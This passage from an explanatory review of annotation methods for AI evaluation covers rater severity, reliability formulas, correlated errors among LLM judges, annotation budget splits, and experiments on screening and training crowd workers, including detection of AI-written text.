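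Sending each item to several annotators does not always solve this. If Ana, Ben and Carla score all of one batch and Dina, Emre and Farid all of another, the requester can compare annotators within each trio but not across trios. Software may hide the problem. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* warns that Facets, a program that fits models of this kind, reports one of infinitely many equally likely solutions in this situation. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* therefore recommends starting the analysis as soon as the first ratings arrive, while there is still time to change who scores what.

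*Rating, Judges and Fairness* describes linking annotators either by rotating the pairings or by having everyone score some common items. Failing that, the requester can assign items at random and assume that each annotator received items of about the same average quality. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, modeled each rating as an overall mean plus an annotator's offset plus a residual that contains both item quality and error. An annotator who happens to get weak items therefore looks severe. Only 60% of the items reached the target of three annotators, and the researchers recommend completing each batch before releasing the next.

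If every annotator scores every item, differences in severity don't bias comparisons between items. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four annotators scored 148 submissions from teams, some of which had worked with AI. Their estimated biases were −1.37, −0.24, 0.67 and 0.94 points, so the most severe and most generous annotators were more than two points apart. Each team's average included the same four biases, so correcting for them changed no team's score. Krippendorff's alpha was close to zero because it counts differences in severity as disagreement, but the annotators' team scores correlated at 0.35 to 0.55. A requester who looked only at alpha might have discarded usable data.

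A fixed offset is less realistic near the ends of a scale, because a severe annotator cannot go below 1. The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, avoids this by working with odds. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write it as

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

where $\theta$ is the item's level on whatever the scale measures, $\delta$ is how hard it is to score high on the particular question, $\alpha$ is the annotator's severity (here larger means more severe) and $\tau_k$ is the threshold for score $k$. Raising an annotator's severity by 1 multiplies the odds of the higher score by $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37.

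Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied a version of this model to OpenAI's summarisation data, in which 15 trained annotators scored news summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI models. Their version also gives each annotator separate thresholds, which show who avoids the ends of the scale. One annotator, R10, was severe and kept to the middle of the scale. In the raw averages, T5 scored highest of the AI models. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the human-written summaries.

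This ranking needs some caution. Most annotators scored all 19 summaries of an article, so severity alone should have affected every source about equally. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the model separately for each source, because they could not estimate a version with source as a term. Separate fits share a zero point only under a further assumption, such as equal average severity in each. The researchers call their work a proof of concept.

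### Reliability and the Spearman–Brown formula

Severity and random error both shrink when a requester averages over more annotators. The reliability of a single score, $\rho_1$, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between items. It is also the correlation to expect between two different annotators' scores of the same items. If each item gets its own random set of K annotators, averaging divides the rest of the variance by K, and the reliability of the mean is

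$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho_1}{1 + (K-1)\rho_1}$$

If a single annotator's reliability is 0.39, the Spearman–Brown formula gives three annotators a combined reliability of (3 × 0.39) / (1 + 2 × 0.39) = 1.17 / 1.78, or about 0.66. Four annotators give 0.72, five 0.76 and eight 0.84. Going from eight to twenty adds less than 0.1.

The figure of 0.39 comes from judgements of how creative drawings are. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026), in *PainterBench*, calculated it from an older collection in which 50 people had rated 11,075 human drawings. They were planning a similar study of drawings by AI models and wanted a reliability of at least 0.75. Solving the formula for K gives

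$$K \ge \frac{3(1-\rho_1)}{\rho_1}$$

which is 4.7 for a reliability of 0.39, so five annotators would do.

They ran a pilot with 30 drawings instead of assuming that their own crowd would be as consistent. The pilot gave a single-annotator reliability of 0.33, which would require seven annotators. Because the pilot was small, they planned for the lower end of the confidence interval, 0.21, and hired twelve. The twelve ratings together had a reliability of 0.80, which implies roughly 0.25 for a single annotator. With seven annotators, the reliability would have been about 0.70, below the study's target.

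These calculations count severity as error, so a requester who can estimate and remove it needs fewer annotators. Suppose that 39% of the variance comes from the items, 20% from severity and 41% from random error. Removing severity raises the single-annotator reliability to 0.39 / 0.80, or 0.49, so reaching a reliability of 0.75 takes four annotators instead of five. This reduction depends on annotators sharing enough items to estimate severity well.

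A reliability of 0.84 means that another eight people from the same annotator pool would produce similar averages. Like high agreement, it does not prove that the averages are accurate, because the formula counts a mistake shared by all annotators as part of the items' quality.

### When annotators make the same mistakes

A second formula deals with shared mistakes. Suppose each annotator's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two annotators have correlation $r$. The error in the mean of K annotators then has variance

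$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\,\bigl(1 + (K-1)r\bigr)$$

Independent annotators would have reached the same variance with a smaller number of people, the effective number of annotators:

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)r}$$

Five annotators with $r = 0.2$ are worth 5 / 1.8, or about 2.8 independent ones. As K grows, the effective number approaches $1/r$ and never passes it:

| Annotators | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 |
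|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 25 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Limit | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

The denominator is the same as in the Spearman–Brown formula, with $r$ in place of $\rho_1$. A requester can calculate $\rho_1$, the correlation between annotators' scores, from the scores alone, but needs the right answers to calculate $r$, the correlation between their errors.

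Even $r$ does not detect a bias that everyone in the pool shares equally. If every annotator scores outputs a point too high on average, their errors could still vary independently around that average, and $r$ could be zero. The mean of a thousand annotators would still be a point too high. This may not matter for ranking two chatbots, since the extra point cancels, but it matters for deciding whether either is good enough to release.

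*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) is the clearest recent measurement of shared error, and it uses language models as the annotators. Nine models from seven families judged whether one short text followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items already had labels from 100 people, and the majority label was treated as correct. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Five of them were equivalent to 1.96, and adding more similar judges could not raise the number above about 2.6.

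The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli simulated a panel whose judges had the same individual error patterns but voted independently, and it was right on about 94%. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

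Differences in item difficulty, as measured by how much people disagreed, explain little of the correlation between judges' errors. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the average correlation fell to 0.060. Mixing judges from different developers did not help much, as the three most similar pairs each came from two different companies. The Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each judge's confusion matrix, got 70.7% of items right, slightly less than the plain vote. In a separate test, the judges chose the better of two replies, which is closer to ordinary evaluation of model outputs. On that test, the nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent judges.

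People did better in Kohli's comparison, but the comparison is weak. Panels of ten human labels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent annotators across three datasets, which corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.08 to 0.16. Kohli drew these labels at random from each item's pooled labels, so the simulated people had no lasting habits and belonged to no groups. The human majority also defined the right answer, so a mistake that most people make could not count as an error. Ten real crowd workers who share a misconception could easily be equivalent to fewer independent annotators than these panels were.

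### More items or more annotators

Most budgets fix the total number of ratings, N × K, where N is the number of items and K is the number of annotators per item. A thousand ratings could cover 1,000 items once, 200 items five times or 50 items twenty times. Researchers commonly use three to five annotators per item, a habit that *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn et al., 2025) traces to work on training data, not evaluation.

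They tested the alternatives with a simulator, which goes through these steps:

1. For each item, it draws a set of label probabilities, such as 70% "toxic" and 30% "not toxic". It draws them from a distribution fitted to a real dataset, so that the artificial items divide opinion about as much as real ones do.
2. It draws K human labels from these probabilities, and K labels from an AI model, A, with the same probabilities. Model A therefore imitates the crowd perfectly.
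3. For a second model, B, it mixes the probabilities with random noise. A setting called $\epsilon$ controls the amount, and at $\epsilon$ = 0.3 the noise makes up 30% of the mixture.
4. It measures how much closer A's labels are to the human labels than B's are.
5. It repeats all this 1,000 times, and another 1,000 times with A's and B's probabilities shuffled so that neither is better. Comparing the two sets of results gives a p-value, roughly the probability that two equally good models would show so large a gap.

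Model A really is better, so a good design should give a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI models in this simulation are labellers, such as toxicity filters, and the experimenters increase K for both the models and the people. A requester who pays people to score a chatbot's replies has a somewhat different problem. For this case, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, suggest dropping the reference labels and simulating only the ratings each model's outputs receive.

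*Forest vs Tree* used five sets of labels from four datasets. The Toxicity dataset contains 107,620 social media comments, DICES contains 350 chatbot conversations that people rated for safety, and D3code contains 4,554 texts that people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness. The fourth dataset contains 2,000 tweets about jobs and provides two sets of labels, which answer different questions about the tweets. The table shows the smallest budget that reached significance at $\epsilon$ = 0.3, with the split between items and annotators that gave the lowest p-value. Item counts are rounded.

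| Labels | Accuracy against the majority label | Distance between full label distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (2 categories) | 2,500 (2,500 items × 1) | 1,000 (8 items × 120) |
| DICES (3 categories) | 1,000 (1,000 × 1) | 500 (6 × 80) |
| D3code (2 categories) | 2,500 (1,250 × 2) | 1,000 (7 × 140) |
| Jobs, first question (5 categories) | 250 (250 × 1) | 250 (6 × 40) |
| Jobs, second question (12 categories) | 500 (5 × 100) | 250 (1 × 240) |

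On every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for at least one metric. The best K was always well above 10 for the distance between distributions and usually 1 or 2 for accuracy.

An example shows why collecting more labels per item helps one metric and hurts the other. Suppose 70% of people call a comment toxic. Model A does so with the same probability, but noise has lowered model B's probability to 64%. With one label each, A matches the human label 58% of the time and B about 56%, a small difference that adds up over many comments. With 100 labels each, the majority label is almost certainly "toxic" for the people and for both models, so the difference between A and B disappears. A metric that compares the whole distributions would still detect the gap between 70% and 64%, and would measure it more precisely than with one label.

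The simulations show the same effect. With 2,500 ratings based on the Toxicity data, A had higher accuracy in 86% of runs with one annotator per item (K = 1), 56% at K = 25 and 23% at K = 250. But accuracy benefits from more annotators per item when there are many categories, presumably because one annotator's label is then a poor guide to the most common label. In simulations with artificial, unbalanced categories, the best K for accuracy rose from 1 with two categories to 10 with five and 80 with twelve.

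On this basis, *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) recommends using more items to check a model against the majority, and more than ten annotators per item to capture the range of opinion. The first recommendation seems sound when there are few categories. The second needs a qualification, because several of the winning designs in the table have fewer than ten items, and one has a single tweet. Six conversations would be too few to judge a chatbot. Such small designs work in the simulation because B is noisier than A on every item, so almost any small set of items reveals the difference. Real models often differ on only a few kinds of item, such as medical questions, and a small sample could miss them.

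The figure of 1,000 ratings also depends on how different the models are. Homan and colleagues had earlier simulated numerical scores, mostly with smaller differences between the models. They found that 5 to 10 responses per item were not enough for many common metrics, and that a test set of 1,000 items needed at least 25 annotators per item, or 25,000 ratings, to reach significance on average error. In their simulations, too, the best split between items and annotators depended on the metric. Average error improved more with extra annotators, but the share of items on which model A beats model B improved more with extra items. If A's error on an item is 0.10 and B's is 0.12, more annotators will make both estimates more precise without changing which model has the lower error.

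### Following each annotator across items

Both of these studies treated every label as if it came from a different person. In real crowd work, one person often labels dozens of items, and 50 scores from a severe annotator are not 50 independent pieces of evidence.

In May 2026, Pandita, Welty and colleagues corrected for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real labels from datasets that record who gave each label, instead of generating labels from a fitted distribution. Model A was a second sample of human labels for the same items, and model B was a similar sample with a fraction $\epsilon$ of its labels changed at random.

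DICES suits this approach because every annotator labelled every conversation. One version of the simulation drew a new set of annotators for each conversation, which ignores personal habits. The other drew one set and used it for all conversations. If that set happens to include many severe annotators, they shift the ratings of every conversation in the same direction, and the shift does not average out. With 5,000 ratings, 40 annotators per conversation and $\epsilon$ = 0.3, the p-value for accuracy rose from 0.019 in the first version to 0.045 in the second, only just below the threshold.

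With a smaller difference between the models ($\epsilon$ = 0.2), the effect was more serious. When the analysis ignored annotators' habits, 25,000 ratings were enough to find a significant difference in accuracy, but no budget up to 50,000 ratings was enough once it took those habits into account.

In the Toxicity data, the same people labelled all 20 comments in a batch. Keeping these batches together raised the number of ratings needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500, again at $\epsilon$ = 0.3 and with one annotator per comment in both cases. The number rose because 500 comments make only 25 batches, so with one annotator per comment, the result depends on the habits of 25 people.

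The correction makes evaluation more expensive, but the earlier advice about metrics still holds. On DICES at $\epsilon$ = 0.3, 1,000 ratings were still enough for the average difference between label distributions, though the best number of annotators per conversation rose from 40 to 100. The exact numbers are uncertain because DICES contains only about 43,000 safety ratings from 123 people. A simulation with 50,000 ratings has to reuse some of them, and it cannot show what would happen with a larger or different pool of annotators. Pandita and colleagues could use only three datasets because few others have many labels per item and identify the annotators. A requester who wants to repeat the analysis would therefore need to keep each worker's ID with the labels.

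### What random noise leaves out

In all of these simulations, the worse model is a noisy copy of the better one, so the right answer is known in advance. Real models rarely differ in this way. One chatbot may write longer replies than another, flatter users more or state its mistakes more confidently. If annotators share a preference for these traits, their bias interacts with the difference between the models, which doesn't happen when the only difference is random noise.

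The simulators also treat the human labels as correct, so a model that repeats the crowd's mistakes gets a perfect score. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that significance tests measure only sampling error and would not reveal that a sample is unrepresentative. *Forest vs Tree* tested only one kind of noise, and its researchers could not afford to collect new data to check the recommendations.

More annotators can make a biased result more convincing. Suppose two chatbots are equally good, but every annotator gives the second one an extra 0.2 points because its replies are longer. The random error in each rating has a standard deviation of one point, and each chatbot answers 100 questions. With one annotator per reply, the gap of 0.2 is 1.4 standard errors, and the requester would attribute it to chance. With five annotators per reply, it is 3.2 standard errors, and the requester would conclude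 that the second chatbot is significantly better.

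## Experiments on screening and training crowd workers

Instead of hiring more annotators, a requester can try to get better ones, by screening workers before the job, checking them during it or teaching them how to do it. The common controls catch different problems:

| Control | How it works | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-rate filter | Admits only workers with, say, 98% of past work approved | Workers with many rejections | Poor work that requesters approved anyway |
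| Country filter | Admits only workers registered in certain countries | Many workers who read the language poorly | Workers who disguise their location |
| Qualification test | Workers judge sample items before the job | Misunderstanding of the task | People who are careful only during the test |
| Gold questions | Items with known answers appear among the normal ones | Guessing, and some errors that the whole pool shares | Bias on items unlike the gold ones |
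| Attention checks | An item contains an instruction such as "choose 2 here" | Workers who do not read | Workers who read but judge badly |
| Timing | The requester discards work that was too fast for reading | Skimming | Slow carelessness |
| Cap on items per worker | Nobody may do more than, say, 20 items | Results that depend on one person's habits | Poor work by many different people |
| Training | Workers practise on items and see the answers | False beliefs about the task | Lack of effort |
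| Reference text | A human-written text appears beside the output | Scores that drift because workers have no standard | Errors that workers cannot spot in either text |

### The arithmetic of gold questions

Suppose a job contains ten gold questions with two possible answers each, and the requester keeps only workers who get at least eight right. A worker who answers each question correctly with probability $p$ passes with probability

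$$\sum_{k=8}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}$$

For a guesser, $p$ is 0.5 and the sum is (45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024, or about 5%. For a worker who is right 80% of the time it is 0.30 + 0.27 + 0.11, or about 68%. The test therefore keeps out most guessers, but it also turns away almost a third of these fairly good workers. A longer test can do better, depending on the pass mark:

| Pass mark | Guesser | Right 80% of the time | Right 90% of the time |
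|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 5% | 68% | 93% |
| 16 of 20 | 0.6% | 63% | 96% |
| 14 of 20 | 6% | 91% | 99.8% |

A 20-question test with a pass mark of 16 excludes nearly all guessers but does not help workers who are 80% accurate, because their expected score is exactly 16. Lowering the pass mark to 14 lets almost all of these workers through, and hardly more guessers than the short test does. The longer test requires ten more judgements per worker, which provide no new information about the model.

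The mix of correct answers among the gold questions also affects whether spammers pass. If nine of the ten questions show safe outputs, a spammer who always answers "safe" gets nine right and passes. With five safe and five unsafe outputs, the same spammer gets five right and fails.

A total score can also hide bias. The over-cautious annotator in the earlier table of four invented annotators flagged 98% of unsafe outputs but also 40% of safe ones. On a balanced test of ten questions, she would pass about 65% of the time, almost as often as an unbiased worker who is right 80% of the time. To detect her bias, a requester should count missed unsafe outputs and false alarms separately, and would need many more than five questions of each kind to measure it well.

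Gold questions can also expose a shared error, for instance if nearly all the workers get a pharmacist's question about a painkiller dose wrong.

### Gold questions on matters of opinion

Unlike the pharmacist's question, "Which reply is more helpful?" often has no correct answer, so a gold question of this kind may only measure whether the worker agrees with its author. Suppose the author likes short replies, and so do half of the workers. These workers agree with the author on 90% of the gold questions, and the other half agree on 60%. With a pass mark of 8 out of 10, 93% of the first group pass and 17% of the second. Workers who like short replies then make up 85% of the pool instead of half. Agreement between workers will probably rise as well, so the requester may think that quality has improved.

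Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, deal with this problem by choosing only questions on which nearly everyone who pays attention would agree. In one version of their model, a worker makes an effort on a share $\theta$ of the items and guesses on the rest. If a share $p^*$ of attentive people prefer the first reply, the worker chooses it with probability

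$$\theta p^* + \frac{1-\theta}{2}$$

When $p^*$ is 0.95, a fully attentive worker picks the popular reply 95% of the time and a guesser picks it 50% of the time. About seven such questions can distinguish them with an error rate near 5% in each direction. When $p^*$ is 0.6, the attentive worker picks the popular reply only 60% of the time, and the requester would need roughly 270 questions.

Liu and colleagues also recommend that gold questions look like normal items, because workers who recognise test questions can be careful only on those. They selected questions from real preference data using a reward model, a program that predicts which reply people will prefer. In an experiment on Prolific with bonuses at stake, these questions revealed workers' behaviour better than the usual attention checks. Their theory also suggests that longer tests have limited benefit. Ordinary hypothesis tests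 improve exponentially with the number of questions $n$, but when workers know about the bonus and adjust their effort to the test, the rate is only $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$.

Screening questions with obvious answers measure effort. They cannot show which way a worker tends to judge items that people disagree about, which is usually what a requester studying bias wants to know. But they select far less for workers who share the question writer's taste, so they seem the right choice for subjective work.

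A more lenient alternative is to accept a range of answers. For *Play Favorites* (2025), three experts scored each gold item, and any score from their lowest to their highest counted as accurate. This allows for real disagreement but weakens the test on items where opinions differ. If the experts give 2, 3 and 5 on a five-point scale, four of the five possible scores count as accurate, so someone who picks at random is right 80% of the time. The same project also used deliberately bad outputs as attention checks, which almost anyone should score low.

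Requesters can also ask workers to explain their choices. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected a large set of preferences between model replies, checked workers' attention and their written justifications. Justifications let workers with unusual opinions show that they read both replies. However, someone has to read the justifications, and workers can use a language model to write them.

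### What attention checks miss

The same project shows how strict current attention checks can be. They made up 9.4% of its training tasks, and workers who failed two or more had to leave. The organisers handled workers in groups of 500, each from one country and language, and no group could start the main job until it had passed 85% of its checks. In total, they removed more than 350 people for failing several quality or performance checks.

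Passing a check shows only that the worker read that item. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), annotators labelled German TikTok comments, and the qualification test included about ten checks per 100 items. One annotator passed the checks but hardly agreed with the others on whether a comment portrayed immigrants negatively (average kappa 0.13). The researchers excluded this annotator and another who had passed only two of three checks, which fell below the 80% threshold. The second exclusion is harder to defend, because a careful worker who fails 5% of checks has a 14% chance of failing at least one of three.

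In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowd workers passed a check designed to be simple and visible. The researchers had already filtered the participants, run several pilots and offered a bonus for passing. After spending almost £800, they concluded that crowd workers are unsuitable for tasks with long texts and possibly subjective judgements. One failed project is weak evidence for such a general conclusion, but it shows that a bonus and a prior filter may not be enough. Two language models, Gemma 3 and o3-mini, passed the same check, so it would not have caught workers who used AI to answer.

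### Filters on a worker's record

Approval-rate filters are popular because they are free to set up. *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026), an economics experiment, admitted only Mechanical Turk workers in the US with an approval rate above 95% and more than 500 approved tasks (HITs). It cited older findings that workers with a good reputation fail attention checks less often.

*Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) describes a more direct test. Mechanical Turk workers labelled Reddit posts as for Brexit, against it or neither, with eight workers per post. The researchers ran batches of 200 posts with different settings and measured what share of the workers chose the majority label, leaving out posts on which fewer than five of the eight agreed. Their main results were:

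- Raising the minimum approval rate from 96% to 98% and the minimum number of HITs from 100 to 1,000 increased agreement from 0.716 to 0.748. Each batch then took about four days instead of less than one.
- Admitting only workers from the US, UK, Australia and Canada increased agreement from 0.716 to 0.742. With UK workers alone it was 0.842, but there were too few of them to finish the batch.
- A qualification test of ten posts almost stopped the work. Of 47 people who took it, 11 scored at least 80%, and workers completed only 20 of 1,600 HITs.

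The best combination, which did not include the test, reached an agreement of 0.798. But when the main job began with these settings, agreement fell to 0.746 and then 0.710. Several of the busiest workers were labelling posts without reading them. They had kept high approval rates because many requesters avoid rejecting work, for fear of bad reviews on sites where workers rate requesters.

The researchers then removed workers who matched the majority of their colleagues on fewer than 25% of posts, and paid for new labels. Agreement in the two batches rose to 0.866 and 0.908. Removing people who disagree with the majority raises agreement with it almost by definition, so these figures are less impressive than they look. The cut-off was also oddly low, because someone choosing at random among three labels would match the majority a third of the time and usually survive. Later batches were open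 only to workers who had given at least 20 labels and had at least 50% agreement, which excludes random guessers. But 78% of the final labels were "neither", so a worker who always chose "neither" would have passed easily, although a confusion matrix would have shown the habit.

### Story ratings on Mechanical Turk in 2021

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, tested several controls on a then-typical evaluation of model outputs. The model they used, GPT-2, is obsolete, but most of the problems they found concern the workers.

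They first surveyed 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 in which researchers used Mechanical Turk to evaluate stories, puns and similar texts. The most common design was a five-point scale with three workers per item. Fourteen papers did not give the number of workers per item, 32 did not mention any worker qualifications and 35 did not mention pay. Only 11 described a country filter or language test, although all the texts were in English.

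Karpinska and colleagues then took 200 story prompts from Reddit. For each prompt they had a human-written story and one by GPT-2, both of up to 150 words. Three workers scored each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. No worker could take part in more than one experiment. The results for the coherence of the human stories were:

| Workers admitted | Mean score | Krippendorff's alpha |
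|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 3.92 | 0.02 |
| Approval rate above 90% | 4.07 | 0.06 |
| Also at least 1,000 approved HITs | 3.85 | 0.08 |
| Also in an English-speaking country, day 1 | 4.11 | 0.14 |
| The same filters, day 2 | 3.92 | −0.03 |
| The same filters, day 3 | 4.05 | 0.13 |
| The same approval filters, but outside English-speaking countries | 3.45 | −0.01 |

The country filter made a clear difference, but the effect of the approval filters is hard to judge because scores varied about as much between days with identical filters as between different filters. On day 2, agreement was lower with the strictest filters than it had been with no filter.

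The means vary more between days than they would by chance if all ratings were independent. Each mean comes from 600 ratings with a standard deviation of about one point, so the difference between two days should have a standard error of about 0.06, but days 1 and 2 differed by 0.19. A likely reason is that each day's mean depended heavily on which workers took part. Most workers rated one or two stories, while a few rated more than half of them.

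Many of the productive workers were also too fast. Mechanical Turk recorded how long each HIT was open, but workers often accepted several at once and did them in turn, which inflated the times. Karpinska and colleagues therefore measured the time between one submission and the next. One worker averaged 360 seconds by Amazon's measure but 22 seconds by theirs, with a median of 13. The researchers removed everyone whose median was below 40 seconds, which deleted 42% of the ratings on average and between 20% and 72% in individual experiments. On day 2, removing these workers raised the coherence rating of the human stories from 3.92 to 4.33. Requiring a 99% approval rate and 10,000 approved tasks barely helped, as 35% of the ratings still came from workers who were too fast.

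Karpinska and colleagues recommend limiting how many items each worker annotates. This would make the average depend less on a few people, but it would also make their biases harder to measure. For detecting bias, a moderate cap combined with a check on how fast workers annotate seems better than a very low cap.

#### Rating stories alone or side by side

The most striking result came from the comparison with GPT-2:

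| Annotators and design | Coherence, GPT-2 | Coherence, human | Relevance, GPT-2 | Relevance, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, one kind of story only | 3.82 | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.44 | 3.46 to 3.71 |
| Workers, both stories side by side | 3.39 | 3.83 | 2.70 | 3.49 |
| English teachers, one kind at a time | 3.73 | 4.38 | 2.54 | 3.82 |

Workers who saw only GPT-2's stories scored them almost as high as other workers had scored the human ones. When workers saw both stories for a prompt together, the gap between the scores grew to 0.44 points for coherence and 0.79 for relevance. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that workers who see only incoherent stories become more generous, and that a human story gives them a standard for comparison.

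The side-by-side design also has a statistical advantage, because every worker rated both kinds of story and a worker's severity therefore cancelled out of the comparison. In the first design, nobody rated both kinds, so higher ratings could have come from either better stories or more generous workers.

The three teachers rated the human stories first and GPT-2's a week later, without knowing that a machine had written the second set. They found a large difference without seeing the stories side by side. This is partly evidence of expertise, but the teachers also had an advantage over the workers in the first design, because the same three people rated everything. They said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a consistent scale, more than most workers ever rated.

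The teachers' agreement was also low, with an alpha for coherence of 0.14 on the human stories and 0.17 on GPT-2's. Two of them later met to discuss the 60 ratings they differed on most. In about 20% of cases, one of them disagreed with their own earlier score, usually because of a lapse. They reached a consensus on 80% of the stories, and the remaining differences came from how strict each teacher was. Three certified teachers from Upwork, a freelancing platform, repeated the whole task with similar results.

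Rating 200 stories cost $144 with Mechanical Turk workers, $187.50 with the first group of teachers and $262.50 with the teachers from Upwork. Three annotators rated each story, so each rating cost 24, 31 and 44 cents respectively. But if the requester has to discard 42% of the Mechanical Turk ratings, each usable one costs 41 cents, which is more than the first group of teachers cost.

### Two-stage screening for summaries

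Karpinska and colleagues mostly removed poor workers after paying them. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, tried to find good workers beforehand. They admitted 200 Mechanical Turk workers in the US, all with an approval rate of at least 99% and more than 1,000 approved HITs, and put them through two stages of screening.

In the first stage, workers learned six criteria for a good summary, such as faithfulness to the article, and explained the task in their own words. They then judged three summaries on all six criteria. The last summary contained an attention check, which 62 workers failed. Eight workers matched the researchers' answers on every judgement and 18 made one mistake, and these 26 went on to the next stage. The test was severe, since a worker who is right 90% of the time would get all 18 judgements right only 15% of the time.

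In the second stage, workers spent about an hour scoring 40 summaries from 1 to 10. Only 12 people finished. The whole process cost $514, or about $43 for each worker found.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the 12 workers a new task, scoring how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Eight completed it, and their alpha was 0.534. Another 276 workers, who had met the basic filters on country and past work, did the same task and had an alpha of only 0.080, which is further evidence that such filters do little on their own. Part of the gap may be due to practice, since these workers did about two HITs each and the screened ones did 30.

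Filtering the unscreened workers' data afterwards worked less well. Removing people who worked too fast or did fewer than three HITs left alpha almost unchanged. Keeping only those with a competence score above 0.5 from MACE, the model that separates spammers from competent annotators, raised alpha to 0.380 but left an average of 2.4 workers per HIT. With a threshold of 0.7, alpha reached 0.754, but 12 of the 30 HITs had no workers left.

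High agreement among the screened workers did not show that they were right. In the hour-long task, they agreed with one another more closely than three researchers did, but on a sample of 50 questions their scores had a correlation of 0.03 with those of experts. The 95% confidence interval was wide (−0.61 to 0.65), so Zhang and colleagues draw no conclusion about how well the workers matched the experts. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 (0.41 to 0.96). The process quite possibly selected people who approached the task in the same way as one another but differently from the experts.

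### Can training help?

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested whether Mechanical Turk workers could tell if a person or a machine had written a story, news article or recipe, a task with a definite answer. Each worker read five texts, and 130 workers took part for each combination of text type and model. All had passed filters on approval rate, experience and country. The researchers also rejected 18.6% of participants across the whole study, mostly because their written explanations were copied, vague or inconsistent with their answers. The remaining workers were right 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. The screening therefore selected workers who tried to do the task, but did not ensure that they could do it.

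The workers' explanations suggest why they misjudged texts. Nearly half of their comments concerned grammar, spelling and style, which GPT-3 already handled well, and only a quarter concerned the content. Many workers believed that machines made grammatical mistakes or could not write about feelings. This shared error skewed their judgments towards "human", the label they gave to about 65% of the texts when only half were written by people.

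Clark and colleagues tried three short kinds of training on new workers:

| Training | Accuracy | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $1.25 |
| Written advice on what to look for | 52% | $1.25 |
| Three practice texts with explained answers | 55% | $1.75 |
| Three pairs of human and machine texts with explained answers | 53% | $2.25 |

Only the practice texts gave a statistically significant improvement overall, and the improvement was not significant within any single type of text. Practice also changed how workers judged, with half of their comments now concerning content. They recognised about 50% of GPT-3's texts, up from 36%, while the share of human texts they mistook for GPT-3's rose by only about four percentage points. At 55% accuracy, a majority vote of five workers with independent errors would still be right only 59% of the time.

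Newer work suggests that the training was too short. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 Czech speakers each judged 17 pairs of short texts, with one text in each pair by a person and the other by GPT-4o. A randomly chosen group learned the right answer after every pair and was correct 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the group without feedback. Only the group with feedback improved as it went along. Without feedback, people made the most mistakes when they felt most certain.

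The participants were mainly volunteers and students, and choosing between two texts is easier than judging one, so crowd workers might not reach 65%. But because participants were randomly assigned, the result is good evidence that feedback helps. Milička and colleagues gave no advice about what to look for, and the participants worked it out from the answers. A requester could do the same by revealing the answers to some gold questions, although on matters of opinion this would teach workers the taste of whoever wrote the answers.

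Selecting people with relevant experience may help much more. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired annotators on Upwork to judge whether whole articles were AI-generated. Four who rarely or never used AI for writing flagged 57% of GPT-4o's articles and 52% of the human ones, little better than guessing. One who edited AI text every day was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with a similar background, who all did about as well on the same articles without training or feedback.

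These five experienced annotators then judged 300 articles, including some by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, and their majority label was wrong on only one. Individual annotators were less reliable. One recognised only 17% of o1-pro's articles as AI-generated, and none after the researchers instructed the model to make its articles seem more human. The other four did not share this bias, so the majority label was still right on 29 of the 30 original o1-pro articles and all 30 of those written to seem more human.

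The sample is tiny, and the AI texts in both trials came from 2024 models. Still, the results temper the pessimistic reading of Clark and colleagues' experiment, since some people can detect text from models much better than GPT-3. They also support its finding that ordinary annotators perform near chance and are overconfident. In Russell and colleagues' study, the inexperienced annotators rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5, close to the experienced annotators' 4.4.

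### Exclusions and reporting

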